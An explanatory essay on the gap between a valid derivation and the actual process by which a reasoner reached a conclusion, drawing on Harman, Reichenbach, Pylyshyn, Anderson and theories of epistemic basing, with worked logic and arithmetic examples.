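# Whether a Valid Derivation Shows How a Reasoner Reached a Conclusion

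## What is the difference between a conclusion that follows and a conclusion that is drawn?

A conclusion follows from a set of premises when it cannot be false if they are all true. A logician can show that it follows by writing out a derivation, a series of small steps from the premises to the conclusion. The derivation does not show whether any person or machine reached the conclusion by going through those steps. Philosophers have treated that as a separate question since at least the nineteenth century. The difference matters to psychologists who study how people solve logic problems and to historians who want to know how a mathematician found a theorem. It also matters for language models, which often write out a chain of reasoning before they give an answer. In each case, showing that the reasoner actually followed the steps requires evidence beyond the derivation itself.

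Schechter's *Deductive Reasoning* gives the example of someone in a dark room who works out that the bulb has burned out. A small change to the example shows the difference. Maria comes home to a dark hall. She believes that if the hall is dark, then either the switch is off or the bulb has burned out. She can see that the hall is dark and that the switch is on. These three beliefs imply that the bulb has burned out, but Maria believes this only because her brother phoned at lunchtime to tell her. She has never put the three beliefs together. If a neighbour asks how she knows, she may well mention the switch and the dark hall. She would then be giving a good argument for her belief without explaining how she came to hold it.

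Implication is the relation between Maria's three beliefs and the conclusion about the bulb. It holds whether or not anyone thinks of it. A derivation is a written or formal sequence of steps, with a rule to license each one. If D stands for "the hall is dark", S for "the switch is off" and B for "the bulb has burned out", it runs:

1. If D, then S or B (premise)
2. D (premise)
3. Not S (premise)
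4. S or B (from 1 and 2)
5. B (from 3 and 4)

Line 4 follows by modus ponens, which permits inferring q from "if p then q" and p. Line 5 follows by disjunctive syllogism, which permits inferring q from "p or q" and "not p".

An inference is the event, in a mind or a computer, of coming to accept a conclusion from premises. The process is the sequence of states that actually led the reasoner to the conclusion. In Maria's case the implication holds and the derivation is correct, but she did not infer the conclusion from the dark hall. The process that led her to it involved a phone call. She might still base her belief on the argument later, once she has thought of it. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it.

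### Harman's argument

The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known modern case for distinguishing implication from inference. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) starts by defining reasoning as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, which removes beliefs as well as adding them. A proof, by contrast, is a structure of propositions. Harman then looks for rules of belief revision that correspond to the rules of logic.

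Harman's test case is modus ponens. Logicians often word it as an instruction to infer q from p and "if p then q", which Harman finds misleading. Modus ponens is a pattern of implication in which p and "if p then q" together imply q, without exception, and it is not about belief. A rule about belief would be a separate rule, for instance that anyone who believes p and believes "if p then q" may also believe q, and this rule does have exceptions.

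One kind of exception arises when q is hard to accept. Suppose Maria unscrews the bulb, tries it in a lamp, and it lights up. Her three beliefs still imply that the bulb has burned out. The sensible course is to give up one of them, most likely the conditional, since a tripped fuse would also leave the hall dark. The derivation remains valid, but it doesn't show which belief to give up. She may also do nothing for the moment. Zach's *Inference vs. Implication* quotes Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who allow that someone who notices such a conflict might go and have lunch, and work out what to do later.

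Other exceptions arise because q is not worth believing. Any belief has infinitely many consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of a man in blue socks, whose belief about his socks implies that either he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. Harman argues that a mind is finite, and that filling it with explicit beliefs in such trivia would be irrational. In a looser sense, people also believe that 10,001 plus 1 is 10,002, that 10,002 plus 1 is 10,003, and so on without end, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it. These implicit beliefs take up no room, but counting them as beliefs credits people with conclusions they have never drawn.

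Harman finds exceptions even to the rule that one should avoid inconsistency. A sensible person who knows she makes mistakes ought to believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, which makes her beliefs inconsistent. In classical logic, inconsistent premises imply every proposition, yet nobody should infer every proposition. This last example depends on the choice of logic, because a contradiction does not imply everything in a paraconsistent logic. Tanaka describes Harman's separation of logic from reasoning as the orthodox view and argues against it on this basis. The exceptions about unwelcome and trivial conclusions do not depend on the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything.

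A proof runs from premises to conclusion because a reader can check it that way, but the person who built it may have begun with the conclusion, looked for a statement that would yield it, and only then looked for premises. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, warns that a linear argument on paper does not mean the thinking was linear, and he expects that the thinking mostly consisted of many adjustments made in parallel. He cites experiments with simulated trials in which participants first gave their opinions on matters such as the reliability of a certain kind of eyewitness identification, and then considered a difficult case. They split over the verdict, but both sides ended up very confident, and their opinions about the evidence had changed along the way. A juror who afterwards argued from the reliability of the witness to the guilt of the defendant could be giving a valid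 argument with a premise they accepted partly because of the verdict.

Most of Harman's examples concern what people ought to believe, whereas the question about Maria is what happened, but they bear on it. If one reasonable person may accept a conclusion while another with the same premises drops one of them, then the implication does not determine whether either person comes to believe the conclusion. Even when someone does believe it, as Maria does, the implication does not determine how they reached it.

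Harman was less sure how far to take the separation. His 1984 paper is largely an account of a theory that failed. He had hoped to use explanation to give logic a special role in reasoning, on the idea that people accept some arguments because the premises make it intelligible why the conclusion is true. But people also see at once that if today is Friday then tomorrow is Saturday, and it is far from clear that this is a truth of logic. He still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning. Two years later, in his book *Change in View*, he denied that there is any "clearly significant way" in which it does, as Feldman (1989) reports in a review. He kept a narrower link, which he states in a part of the book reprinted in a later collection (Harman 2008) as the principle that when one's beliefs immediately imply P, this can be a reason to believe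 P. "Immediately" is a psychological term here, since it depends on what a given person can see at a glance.

Feldman thought Harman had dismissed too quickly the rival rule that people should believe all the obvious consequences of what they believe. Harman objected that a chain of obvious steps can reach any consequence, so the rule would oblige people to believe everything their beliefs imply. Feldman replied with a case in which P obviously implies Q and Q obviously implies R, but the link from P to R is far from obvious. Someone who believes P should then believe Q, but the rule does not require her to believe R until she believes Q. This blocks Harman's argument as he stated it, though a person who fully obeyed the rule would still end up believing every consequence, which would greatly clutter her mind. The reply depends on whether the person in the case has taken the step to Q, which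 is a fact about her that a derivation of R from P does not show.

### Finding a claim and justifying it

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a similar distinction before Harman, in his 1884 book *The Foundations of Arithmetic*. He observed that people often discover the content of a proposition first and prove it rigorously only later, and he concluded that how we arrive at a judgement is a separate question from what justifies us in asserting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* recounts that the book set out, in ordinary language, his view that the basic truths of arithmetic are derivable from purely logical axioms. The distinction protected this view from psychological objections, because how children learn to count, or what a mathematician pictures, is not evidence for or against a claim about what justifies arithmetic.

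In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach wrote that real thinking is vague and fluctuating, and often skips steps that a complete exposition would need. He left the study of real thinking to psychology. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, was to work with a "logical substitute" that keeps the starting point and end point of a piece of thinking but puts justifiable operations between them, "replacing the real intermediate links". Reichenbach borrowed the term "rational reconstruction" for this substitute, and illustrated it with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. He called the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification.

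Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach used the contexts of discovery and justification only to separate epistemology's descriptive task from psychology. He also gave epistemology a critical task and an advisory task. A reconstruction describes the argument a scientist offers, and it may contain logical mistakes, which the critic then has to find. Later writers often took the distinction more broadly, as a plain division between facts about science and standards for judging it.

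On either reading, a rational reconstruction is no evidence about the intermediate steps of someone's thinking, because Reichenbach designed it to replace them. He said so himself, and added that a mismatch with actual thinking is never an objection to a reconstruction. Reconstructions are also easy to mistake for memories. Reichenbach wrote that when people see their thoughts set out in good order, they feel that they understand what they think for the first time. A mathematician might therefore read a tidy proof and sincerely agree that it was what she had in mind, even though she reached the conclusion another way.

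In *Logical Thinking* (1985), the psychologist Johnson-Laird wanted to explain the mental process behind an inference. He held that understanding the logic of an inference, however well, gives us no insight into that process. First, any set of premises has a potentially infinite number of valid conclusions, and logic does not determine which of them a person will draw. Maria's premises imply that the bulb has burned out, but they also imply that the hall is dark and that the switch is not off, so a psychologist would have to explain why anyone draws the first conclusion rather than the others. Second, reaching a valid conclusion does not guarantee that the process used will always yield valid ones.

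An experiment he ran with Bruno Bara illustrates his point. They told university students that Arthur is not related to Bill and that Bill is not related to Charles, then asked whether Arthur is related to Charles. The right answer is that he may or may not be. Most of the students saw this, but one or two concluded that he is not. A student who habitually treated every relation as transitive would make this mistake, but if told that Arthur is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, he would correctly conclude that Arthur is taller than Charles. A correct derivation of that answer is easy to write down, but it would not reveal the habit that produced the answer, or that the same habit leads to mistakes when a relation is not transitive.

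### Replies to Harman

Some critics reject Harman's premise that reasoning is always a matter of revising beliefs, and they hold that logic is highly relevant both to reasoning in general and to belief revision. A good example for their side appears in the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's book on the origins of deduction. Mathematicians have proved that the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, implies a number of other statements, and they could do so without taking a position on the conjecture itself. An abstract by John Corcoran, reproduced in a comment under Zach's post, distinguishes deducing from inferring. To deduce is to determine that one proposition is a consequence of others, while to infer is to judge a proposition true because it is a consequence of propositions one knows to be true. In these terms, the mathematicians deduced the conjecture's consequences without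 inferring them, which is hard to fit into Harman's definition of reasoning.

The critics seem to be right that logic is the subject matter of some reasoning. That does not make a printed proof a record of how someone reached the conclusion, because deducing also happens in a mind at a particular time, and it may have taken a different course from the proof.

A larger group of philosophers accepts that logic and the theory of reasoning are separate subjects but tries to connect them. They look for a bridge principle, John MacFarlane's name for a general rule that leads from facts about implication to norms for belief. *Consequence and normative guidance* argues that a suitable principle can meet Harman's challenge. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, doubts that anyone has yet found a suitable principle that starts from valid arguments, and proposes starting from invalid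 ones. Schechter, surveying the field, reports that few philosophers endorse Harman's stronger claim that logic has no distinctive tie to reasoning.

Suppose one of these principles is correct, for instance that nobody ought to believe the premises of a valid argument while failing to believe its conclusion. Maria complies with it because she believes both the premises and the conclusion, and she would comply just as well if she had worked out the conclusion from the switch. A norm about which beliefs go together therefore does not explain the difference between a conclusion that follows from her premises and one that she draws from them.

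An older and more ambitious view holds that the laws of logic are laws of thought. Kant described logic as containing the necessary rules of thought, meaning rules for how the understanding ought to proceed. Frege, though hostile to psychology in logic, wrote that logical laws prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the modern form of the view by comparing chess with driving. A driver who ignores the traffic code is still driving, but someone who persistently ignores the rules of chess is no longer playing chess. Likewise, on this view, a creature that did not treat logic as a standard for its judgements would not be thinking. Because the standard has to allow for error, defenders require only that a thinker be able to recognise logical mistakes, perhaps with some prompting.

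If thinkers are answerable to the rules of logic simply because they think, then Maria was just as answerable to disjunctive syllogism while she was listening to her brother on the phone. Her answerability therefore doesn't show whether she used the rule on a given occasion. A descriptive version of the view, on which minds actually follow rules like those of logic, would narrow the gap between a derivation and a person's reasoning much more. Many psychologists have proposed such a view, and if it is true, a derivation in the right rules might match a mental process step for step. Experiments would have to test this, and even if it were true of people in general, somebody would still have to show that the rules, and not the phone call, led Maria to her conclusion.

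Dutilh Novaes thinks deduction began as a practice of arguing with other people, which individuals later learned to carry on silently by themselves. The features she treats as central to deduction in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* fit this account. She requires that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and also that each step be clear. Someone who stated the axioms of arithmetic and then announced Fermat's last theorem in a single step could not go wrong, since the theorem is true, but would convince nobody. The size of the steps also varies with the reader, so a proof in a research journal leaves out much that a textbook for students would include.

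She also requires the reasoner to set aside any beliefs about the premises, and there is some evidence that this skill is acquired. In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told unschooled peasants in Uzbekistan that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there are. One man protested that he couldn't say because he had never seen them. Luria's result shows that not everyone argues from bare premises unprompted. This fits the view that the skill originated in debate, but it would also fit any account in which schooling teaches it.

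If Dutilh Novaes is right about the origins, we should expect a gap between derivation and process. The steps of a derivation are there for a listener who may object, and their number and size depend on what that listener will grant. But her account also allows the gap to close at times. A mathematician with long practice in answering objections can raise and answer them in her own head, and the proof she then writes may follow her thinking quite closely. Another mathematician could publish the same proof after guessing the result from examples and filling in the steps for the referees.

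## Why does one valid derivation fit many different processes?

Two mathematicians can publish the same proof after reaching the result in different ways, and the same thing happens with much shorter arguments. Suppose Maria is walking home one evening when her brother phones to tell her that either the hall switch is off or the bulb has burned out. If the switch is off, the hall is dark. If the bulb has burned out, the hall is dark. It follows that the hall is dark. With A for "the switch is off", B for "the bulb has burned out" and C for "the hall is dark", a derivation runs:

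1. A or B (premise)
2. If A then C (premise)
3. If B then C (premise)
4. Suppose A; then C (from 2)
5. Suppose B; then C (from 3)
6. C (from 1, 4 and 5)

Logicians call this a proof by cases. Maria may have reasoned in just this way, considering the switch first and then the bulb, and noticing that the hall is dark either way. Someone else with the same premises could build a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsity for the three letters. By the usual convention, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false.

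| A | B | C | A or B | If A then C | If B then C | All premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | false | no |
| true | false | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | true | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| false | true | false | true | true | false | no |
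| false | false | true | false | true | true | no |
| false | false | false | false | true | true | no |

Three of the eight rows make all the premises true, and C is true in all three, so C follows.

Refutation starts by supposing that the conclusion is false and the hall is not dark. Then the switch is not off, by premise 2, and the bulb has not burned out, by premise 3. But premise 1 requires one or the other, so the supposition leads to a contradiction and the hall must be dark. A computer might reach the conclusion differently. In a 2010 survey of deductive reasoning, Johnson-Laird describes early theorem-proving programs that used a single rule called resolution, which yields "A or C" from "A or B" and "not B or C". Such a program would rewrite premise 2 as "not A or C" and premise 3 as "not B or C". Resolving "A or B" with "not B or C" gives "A or C", and resolving that with "not A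 or C" leaves C.

Some processes involve hardly any logic. A person who has taken a logic course may recognise the "either way" pattern and give the answer that went with it last time. Someone in a hurry may guess that the hall is dark. They all reach C, and anyone with a little training could then write out the six lines above.

Addition works the same way. To find 36 + 59, one pupil adds in columns: 6 + 9 = 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. Another rounds 59 up to 60, gets 96 and subtracts 1. A third has seen the sum before and remembers the answer. If the teacher asks for their working, all three can write out the same column addition, including the carried 1.

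### Weak and strong equivalence

Two processes are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside. Agreeing on a single problem is a much weaker condition. A guesser will soon get another problem wrong, and a pupil who relies on memory will be given a sum whose answer she has not memorised.

According to Johnson-Laird's survey, logicians have proved that, for arguments built from "if", "and", "or" and "not", a standard set of rules can derive exactly the conclusions that truth tables show to be valid. If one person used the rules and another used truth tables, and neither made a mistake, they would accept the same arguments, so their answers wouldn't show which method each had used. Similarly, adding two whole numbers in columns gives the same sum as rounding them and then adjusting, if there are no mistakes.

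Cognitive scientists call this weak equivalence. They reserve strong equivalence for systems that also produce their outputs in the same way, a distinction most associated with Zenon Pylyshyn. According to Dawson's *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, strongly equivalent systems must give the same outputs for the same inputs, follow the same algorithm, and run it on the same architecture. A system's architecture is the set of basic operations it performs without breaking them into smaller ones.

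The condition about architecture matters even for simple sums. Two pupils may both add in columns, but one remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 while the other counts up from 9 on her fingers. The written working describes both methods equally well, but it leaves out how each pupil got 15. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter in his *Computation and Cognition*, proposes that an operation is not basic if there is evidence of intermediate steps, as there plainly is for the pupil who counts. He adds that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that an operation is basic, since a better experiment might still reveal smaller steps.

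An example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan shows why the difference is factual. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and 126 for the input 6. It might be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it might be computing the same product, then adding 2n and subtracting n. Flanagan was inclined to accept both descriptions as explanations of what the computer does. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, objects that they are rival hypotheses, because a machine that adds 2n and then subtracts n passes through a state that the other machine never enters. On his definition, two procedures with the same outputs are strongly equivalent only if their intermediate states match one to one and occur in the same order.

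Buller seems right about this. A programmer could inspect the machine to find out which routine it runs, and knowing that would help predict how the machine would fail.

### Can behaviour ever settle the matter?

In the 1970s psychologists debated whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the question. Nobody can test a representation without also assuming something about the processes that operate on it, and a suitable change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

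His proof constructs the mimic. A theory of some mental task needs an encoding process E, which turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding process D, which turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival form of representation, and let f be a one-to-one translation into it, with a computable inverse f⁻¹ that translates back. The rival theory encodes each stimulus as the translation of the original encoding. Its other two processes, reading each formula from right to left, are:

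T\* = f T f⁻¹

D\* = D f⁻¹

If T turns x into y, then T\* takes f(x), translates it back to x, applies T to get y, and translates y into f(y). D\* then translates the final state back and gives the same response as the original. Each state in the rival theory therefore corresponds to a state in the original. The reaction times also match if each step takes as long as its counterpart, which Anderson ensures by allowing the rival's operations to run as fast as necessary.

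He applied the construction to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind might store the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turn the grid a few degrees at a time until it is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind might store a list of statements about the letter's lines and angles, and change the numbers for its orientation by the same few degrees at each step. Both theories predict that people will take longer to judge a letter that is tilted further. The propositional process can mimic the picture process without translating back and forth at every step, because it can change the angle directly.

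If the columns for 36 + 59 were translated into another code, such as rows of tally marks, the mimic would still have a state corresponding to the carried 1. Anderson's construction therefore does not show that a pupil who remembers 95 could mimic, in every respect, a pupil who carries. It leaves open which code the steps use, but the sequence of steps stays the same. At that level of description, his two models even meet Buller's definition of strong equivalence, and Anderson himself shared the feeling that the distinction between them becomes almost meaningless. But he thought the problem went further, and cited James Townsend's work on the difficulty of telling whether a process does things one after another or all at once, which does concern the sequence of steps.

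Pylyshyn answered that this problem is not unique to psychology. A theorist could hold that the earth is flat and rewrite the laws of physics to fit every observation so far. Scientists reject theories like this because the theories need a new adjustment for each new observation and reveal no general pattern. The same objection applies to a mimic whose author set its speeds to match someone else's predictions.

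Pylyshyn also argued that different kinds of behaviour serve as different kinds of evidence. A theory has to produce the answer to a sum, while the time a person takes, or what she mutters while working, is evidence about how she reached that answer. A program that printed "95" together with a predicted reaction time would not explain the reaction time, however accurate the prediction. To explain it, the program would have to take longer over harder sums because it had more steps to carry out.

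Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, attacked the argument more directly. He held that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and that one of the argument's fallacies was to assume that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. He also argued that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance. Anderson responded to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

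Anderson had never claimed that the choice between theories was entirely arbitrary. He allowed that physiological evidence could in principle settle it, and that parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one code or several. By his account, a theory that reproduces the data perfectly may therefore still be a poor explanation. He discussed reports that people match complex shapes as quickly as simple ones but slow down when matching longer strings of words. A single-code theory could reproduce this pattern only by supposing that the mind holds back its full speed when it handles words, which he thought outrageously inefficient.

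### Data that separate the routes

The size of a truth table doubles with each new letter. If Maria's brother mentions a tripped fuse as another possible cause of the darkness, a proof by cases needs one more case, but the table grows from eight rows to sixteen. With nine possible causes, the proof has nine cases and the table has 1,024 rows. Someone who takes only a little longer with nine causes than with two is very unlikely to be building tables. An irrelevant premise about the kettle would also double the table, but a person reasoning by cases could ignore it.

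Pylyshyn built on this idea a general test he called complexity equivalence. The total number of steps depends on the machine, so he compared how that number changes with the input. A computer that can fetch an entry by name takes about as many steps to look it up in a long table as in a short one. On a Turing machine, which keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Two processes whose step counts grow so differently cannot be the same algorithm. Johnson-Laird points out, however, that the time needed to discover a proof also grows exponentially as the premises get longer, so an experimenter can clearly distinguish the use of truth tables from the use of proofs only on arguments that have short, easily found proofs.

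Pupils who add in columns tend to make mistakes at the carry. A pupil who forgets to carry will answer 85 to 36 + 59, and should do better on 36 + 52, which has no carry. A pupil who rounds 59 to 60 is more likely to answer 97, because she adds 1 when she should subtract it. She should also find 36 + 59 easier than 36 + 55, although both sums involve one carry, because 59 is closer to a round number. Pylyshyn describes how John Seely Brown, Richard Burton and others used this kind of evidence to study children's subtraction, working only from the wrong answers. The errors looked like random, silly mistakes until the researchers postulated many detailed sub-procedures that would produce them.

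Buller rejects errors as evidence because theories that are weakly equivalent to a person must already reproduce every mistake the person makes. This is true by definition, but it applies only to theories that match all of the person's answers. Column addition and rounding agree on all sums only when someone carries them out without mistakes, and real pupils make mistakes.

An unfamiliar case can reveal that a reasoner is relying on memory. A pupil who knows 36 + 59 by heart is unlikely to know 3,647 + 5,968. The same test works for arguments, since people can follow an argument about a subject they don't understand. Johnson-Laird's example is that if a process is nondeterministic then it runs in polynomial time, and this process is nondeterministic, so it runs in polynomial time. He uses it to show that a program that reasons by looking up similar past cases can explain only part of human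 deduction. However, a person who remembers the abstract pattern will cope with new subject matter, so a new pattern is needed to detect her reliance on memory. One could give her "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then D", from which it follows only that C or D.

Proof by cases and refutation are harder to tell apart, because they have similar lengths and work on the same problems. They differ in their intermediate states, since only refutation requires the reasoner to think at some point that the switch is not off. An experimenter could ask people to think aloud, but Pylyshyn warns that they leave out steps and sometimes supply rationalisations. Buller adds that in some experiments people who had only read about a task described the thinking behind it much as the participants had.

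Timing also has a weakness. Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and asked two seconds later whether a particular digit had been on it. If people search the list in order and stop when they find the digit, each extra item should add only half as much time on average when the digit is present as when it is absent. Sternberg found that an extra item added the same time in both cases, and concluded that people search the whole list even after finding the digit. Buller takes this as a reason not to rule out a process for being wasteful, which also weakens Anderson's appeal to efficiency.

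Inferring a reasoner's steps from response times assumes that more steps take more time. Buller argues that this assumption has no support unless each type of mental step corresponds to a type of brain process. If the brain could carry out the same step differently on every occasion, the step might also vary in duration, and a slow answer would not be evidence of extra steps. Pylyshyn agrees that mental steps have no fixed duration by nature, but treats a stable link between steps and times as an empirical hypothesis, which gains support when timing agrees with other methods. It may be enough that extra steps take extra time on average for a given person and task, which experimenters can check without a full theory of the brain. Even then, the result applies only to the time of the test, because practice can turn a slow series of operations into a single fast one. A pupil may come to remember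 answers she once worked out by carrying, while her written working stays the same.

### How much does a valid derivation add?

Buller counts data as relevant to a choice between theories only if they favour one theory over another. A valid derivation usually favours the hypothesis that the reasoner followed it, but often only slightly.

Suppose there are just two possibilities, that Maria followed the steps of the derivation or that she composed it after reaching her conclusion in some other way, and that they start out equally likely. If she followed the steps, she produces a valid derivation with probability 0.95, which allows for slips in writing it down. If she composed it afterwards, the probability is 0.80, because the argument is easy. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that she followed the steps, given that the derivation is valid:

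(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The valid derivation raised the probability that she followed the steps from 0.50 to 0.54. An invalid derivation would have changed it more, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.20, because the probability of producing one is 0.05 if she followed the steps and 0.20 if she did not.

Now change a premise. Tell Maria that if the bulb has burned out, an emergency light comes on, and withdraw the premise that a burned-out bulb leaves the hall dark. It no longer follows that the hall is dark. Suppose she revises her answer correctly with probability 0.9 if she had followed the steps, and with probability 0.2 if she had not. If she does revise it, the result is:

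(0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84

Multiplying the figures this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know how she reached the conclusion. Among people who composed the derivation afterwards, those who got it right must be no better at the changed problem than those who got it wrong. This is doubtful because a good logician is likely to succeed at both. If 0.5 of the people who composed a valid derivation afterwards would also pass the test, the final figure drops from 0.84 to about 0.68. The original 0.2 also depends on most of them having guessed or relied on memory. Someone who had built a truth table and then written out a proof by cases would pass easily, since her conclusion did depend on the premises.

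Validity is stronger evidence when the derivation is hard to compose afterwards. If the probability of composing a valid one afterwards were 0.05 instead of 0.80, a valid derivation alone would raise the probability that Maria followed the steps from 0.50 to 0.95. A long proof might be evidence this strong if she wrote it down within a minute of answering, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. It would be much weaker evidence if she had a week to work on it or a textbook to copy from.

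## What makes a belief rest on its premises?

In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She disregards them and believes he is guilty because a quarter came up heads. If the other jurors asked her to defend her view, she could give a sound argument from the evidence that he is guilty, but her belief would still rest on the coin toss.

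Epistemologists say that the juror has propositional justification, because her evidence supports the defendant's guilt. Her belief lacks doxastic justification, which requires her to hold it for good reasons, not just have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that philosophers generally treat basing as necessary but not sufficient for a justified belief, since a belief can also be based on a bad reason, such as a coin toss. The probabilities for Maria were calculated on the assumption that she either had or had not followed the steps of her derivation. Philosophers propose theories of basing to explain what that difference consists in.

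Donald Davidson gave a causal answer for action in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man at a party has a headache and is also bored. Either is a reason to go home, but he may go home only because of the headache. Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons are causes and held that giving someone's reason just means redescribing the action so that it makes sense. Davidson replied that this doesn't account for the word "because". Boredom makes sense of going home as well as a headache does, but in that case it doesn't explain why the man went. Davidson knew of no better account of the difference than that one reason caused the action and the other did not.

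Turri makes a similar argument about belief. A master butcher can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a scale can. He sees that the scale reads 25 pounds for a slab, and can also tell by eye that it weighs about that much, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Turri thinks that some further fact must explain which one, and that a person's actual reasons must make a difference to what she believes. Causation would account for both points, though Turri admits that a non-causal theory nobody has yet proposed might too.

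### Causes of the right kind

On the simplest causal theory, a belief rests on a reason whenever the reason causes the belief. Alvin Plantinga gave a counterexample. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg and believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

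Paul Moser's 1989 definition adds a condition. A person's belief that P rests on a reason Q if his belief that Q and his associating Q with P together sustain the belief that P in a nondeviant way. To associate them, he must at some time have been aware that Q supports P, though he need not have put this into words. That awareness must also have left him disposed to turn to Q when he thinks only about his evidence for P. The man with the tea was never aware of Sylvia's presence as a sign that his leg hurt, so the definition correctly implies that his belief about his leg does not rest on his belief about Sylvia. But the definition still relies on the word "nondeviant", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories are unsatisfactory until someone explains what that means.

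Moser's word "sustain" also matters, because a cause can sustain a belief without having produced it. Maria's brother produced her belief about the bulb, but if she later works through the argument and comes to rely on it, the argument may sustain her belief even after she learns that he was guessing. Conversely, someone who deduced a theorem years ago and has forgotten the proof did once follow a deduction, but it no longer sustains the belief. Alvin Goldman allows that people may justifiably believe things for reasons they have forgotten, and one could say that such a belief still rests on its original cause, but on Moser's definition it does not. Evidence about what sustains a belief now is therefore not always evidence about how the person reached it.

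Kevin McCain's theory, from 2012, tries to get rid of deviant chains by using interventions. An intervention changes one part of a process to see whether the outcome changes. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way, leaving aside any backup causes, and X is a direct cause if this holds apart from everything else that is causally relevant. A belief rests on a set of reasons, at a given time, if it meets three conditions:

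1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of the belief.
3. The belief would survive the removal of all its other direct causes, as long as these reasons stayed as they are.

Seeing Sylvia is not a direct cause of the belief about the leg, so on McCain's account the belief is not based on it. But the account also implies that a conclusion is not based on premises used only in earlier steps of the reasoning. Suppose Maria does go through the five-line derivation about the bulb. Her conclusion is then based only on the two beliefs she used in the last step, that either the switch is off or the bulb has burned out, and that the switch is not off. It is not based on the dark hall, even though it depends on it. McCain accepts this consequence, but it is awkward for deduction, since we would normally cite the dark hall as one of Maria's reasons.

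A direct cause can also be of the wrong kind. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" routinely leads to the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The link is regular and may be completely direct, so McCain's conditions could hold, yet the man does not infer that there is suffering from the fact that he is having fun.

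Turri explains deviance through dispositions. A glass that falls and breaks manifests its fragility. If someone catches a falling carafe because it is fragile, the carafe stays whole because of its fragility, but its staying whole does not manifest that fragility. Turri calls a habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances a cognitive trait. Examples include trusting what people say, reasoning by modus ponens, and even bad habits such as a common fallacy. A belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests at least one of these traits. The man with the tea has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign of pain, so his belief about his leg does not rest on seeing her.

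Turri leaves manifestation undefined because, he says, people sort such cases easily. The depressive is harder to sort, because his gloomy habit is stable and ends in a judgement. One could exclude his habit by requiring a habit of trusting one thing as a sign of another, which Turri says is missing in Sylvia's case. But the theory would then need an account of this trust, and that account might well bring back something like Moser's awareness of support.

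### The lawyer and the cards

On a doxastic theory, a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks the reason is a good one. In Joseph Tolliver's version, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the believer takes the reason to be evidence for it, and if learning the reason for the first time would make her more confident of the belief. The second condition determines which belief supports the other. A physics student who has measured a pendulum's length and used it to calculate the period knows that she could also calculate the length from the period. But learning the period doesn't make her more confident of the length, because she needed the length to work out the period.

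If only the believer's opinion matters, Maria's belief about the bulb would rest on the switch and the dark hall as soon as she agreed with her neighbour that they were good evidence, even if she would drop the belief once her brother told her he had been joking.

Turri's main counterexample is Martin, who believes there is water under the surface of Mars and that the conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges each to be good evidence for life elsewhere. Worn out by months of job hunting, he neglects the evidence from Mars and believes in life elsewhere only because he thinks the conditions for it are abundant. This may be irrational, but it seems possible, and a doxastic theory rules it out. In another case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cult leader tells a follower, Ezekiel, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes.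 Ezekiel accepts this, as he accepts everything the leader tells him. It would be strange if his belief about the day's weather now rested on his belief in God.

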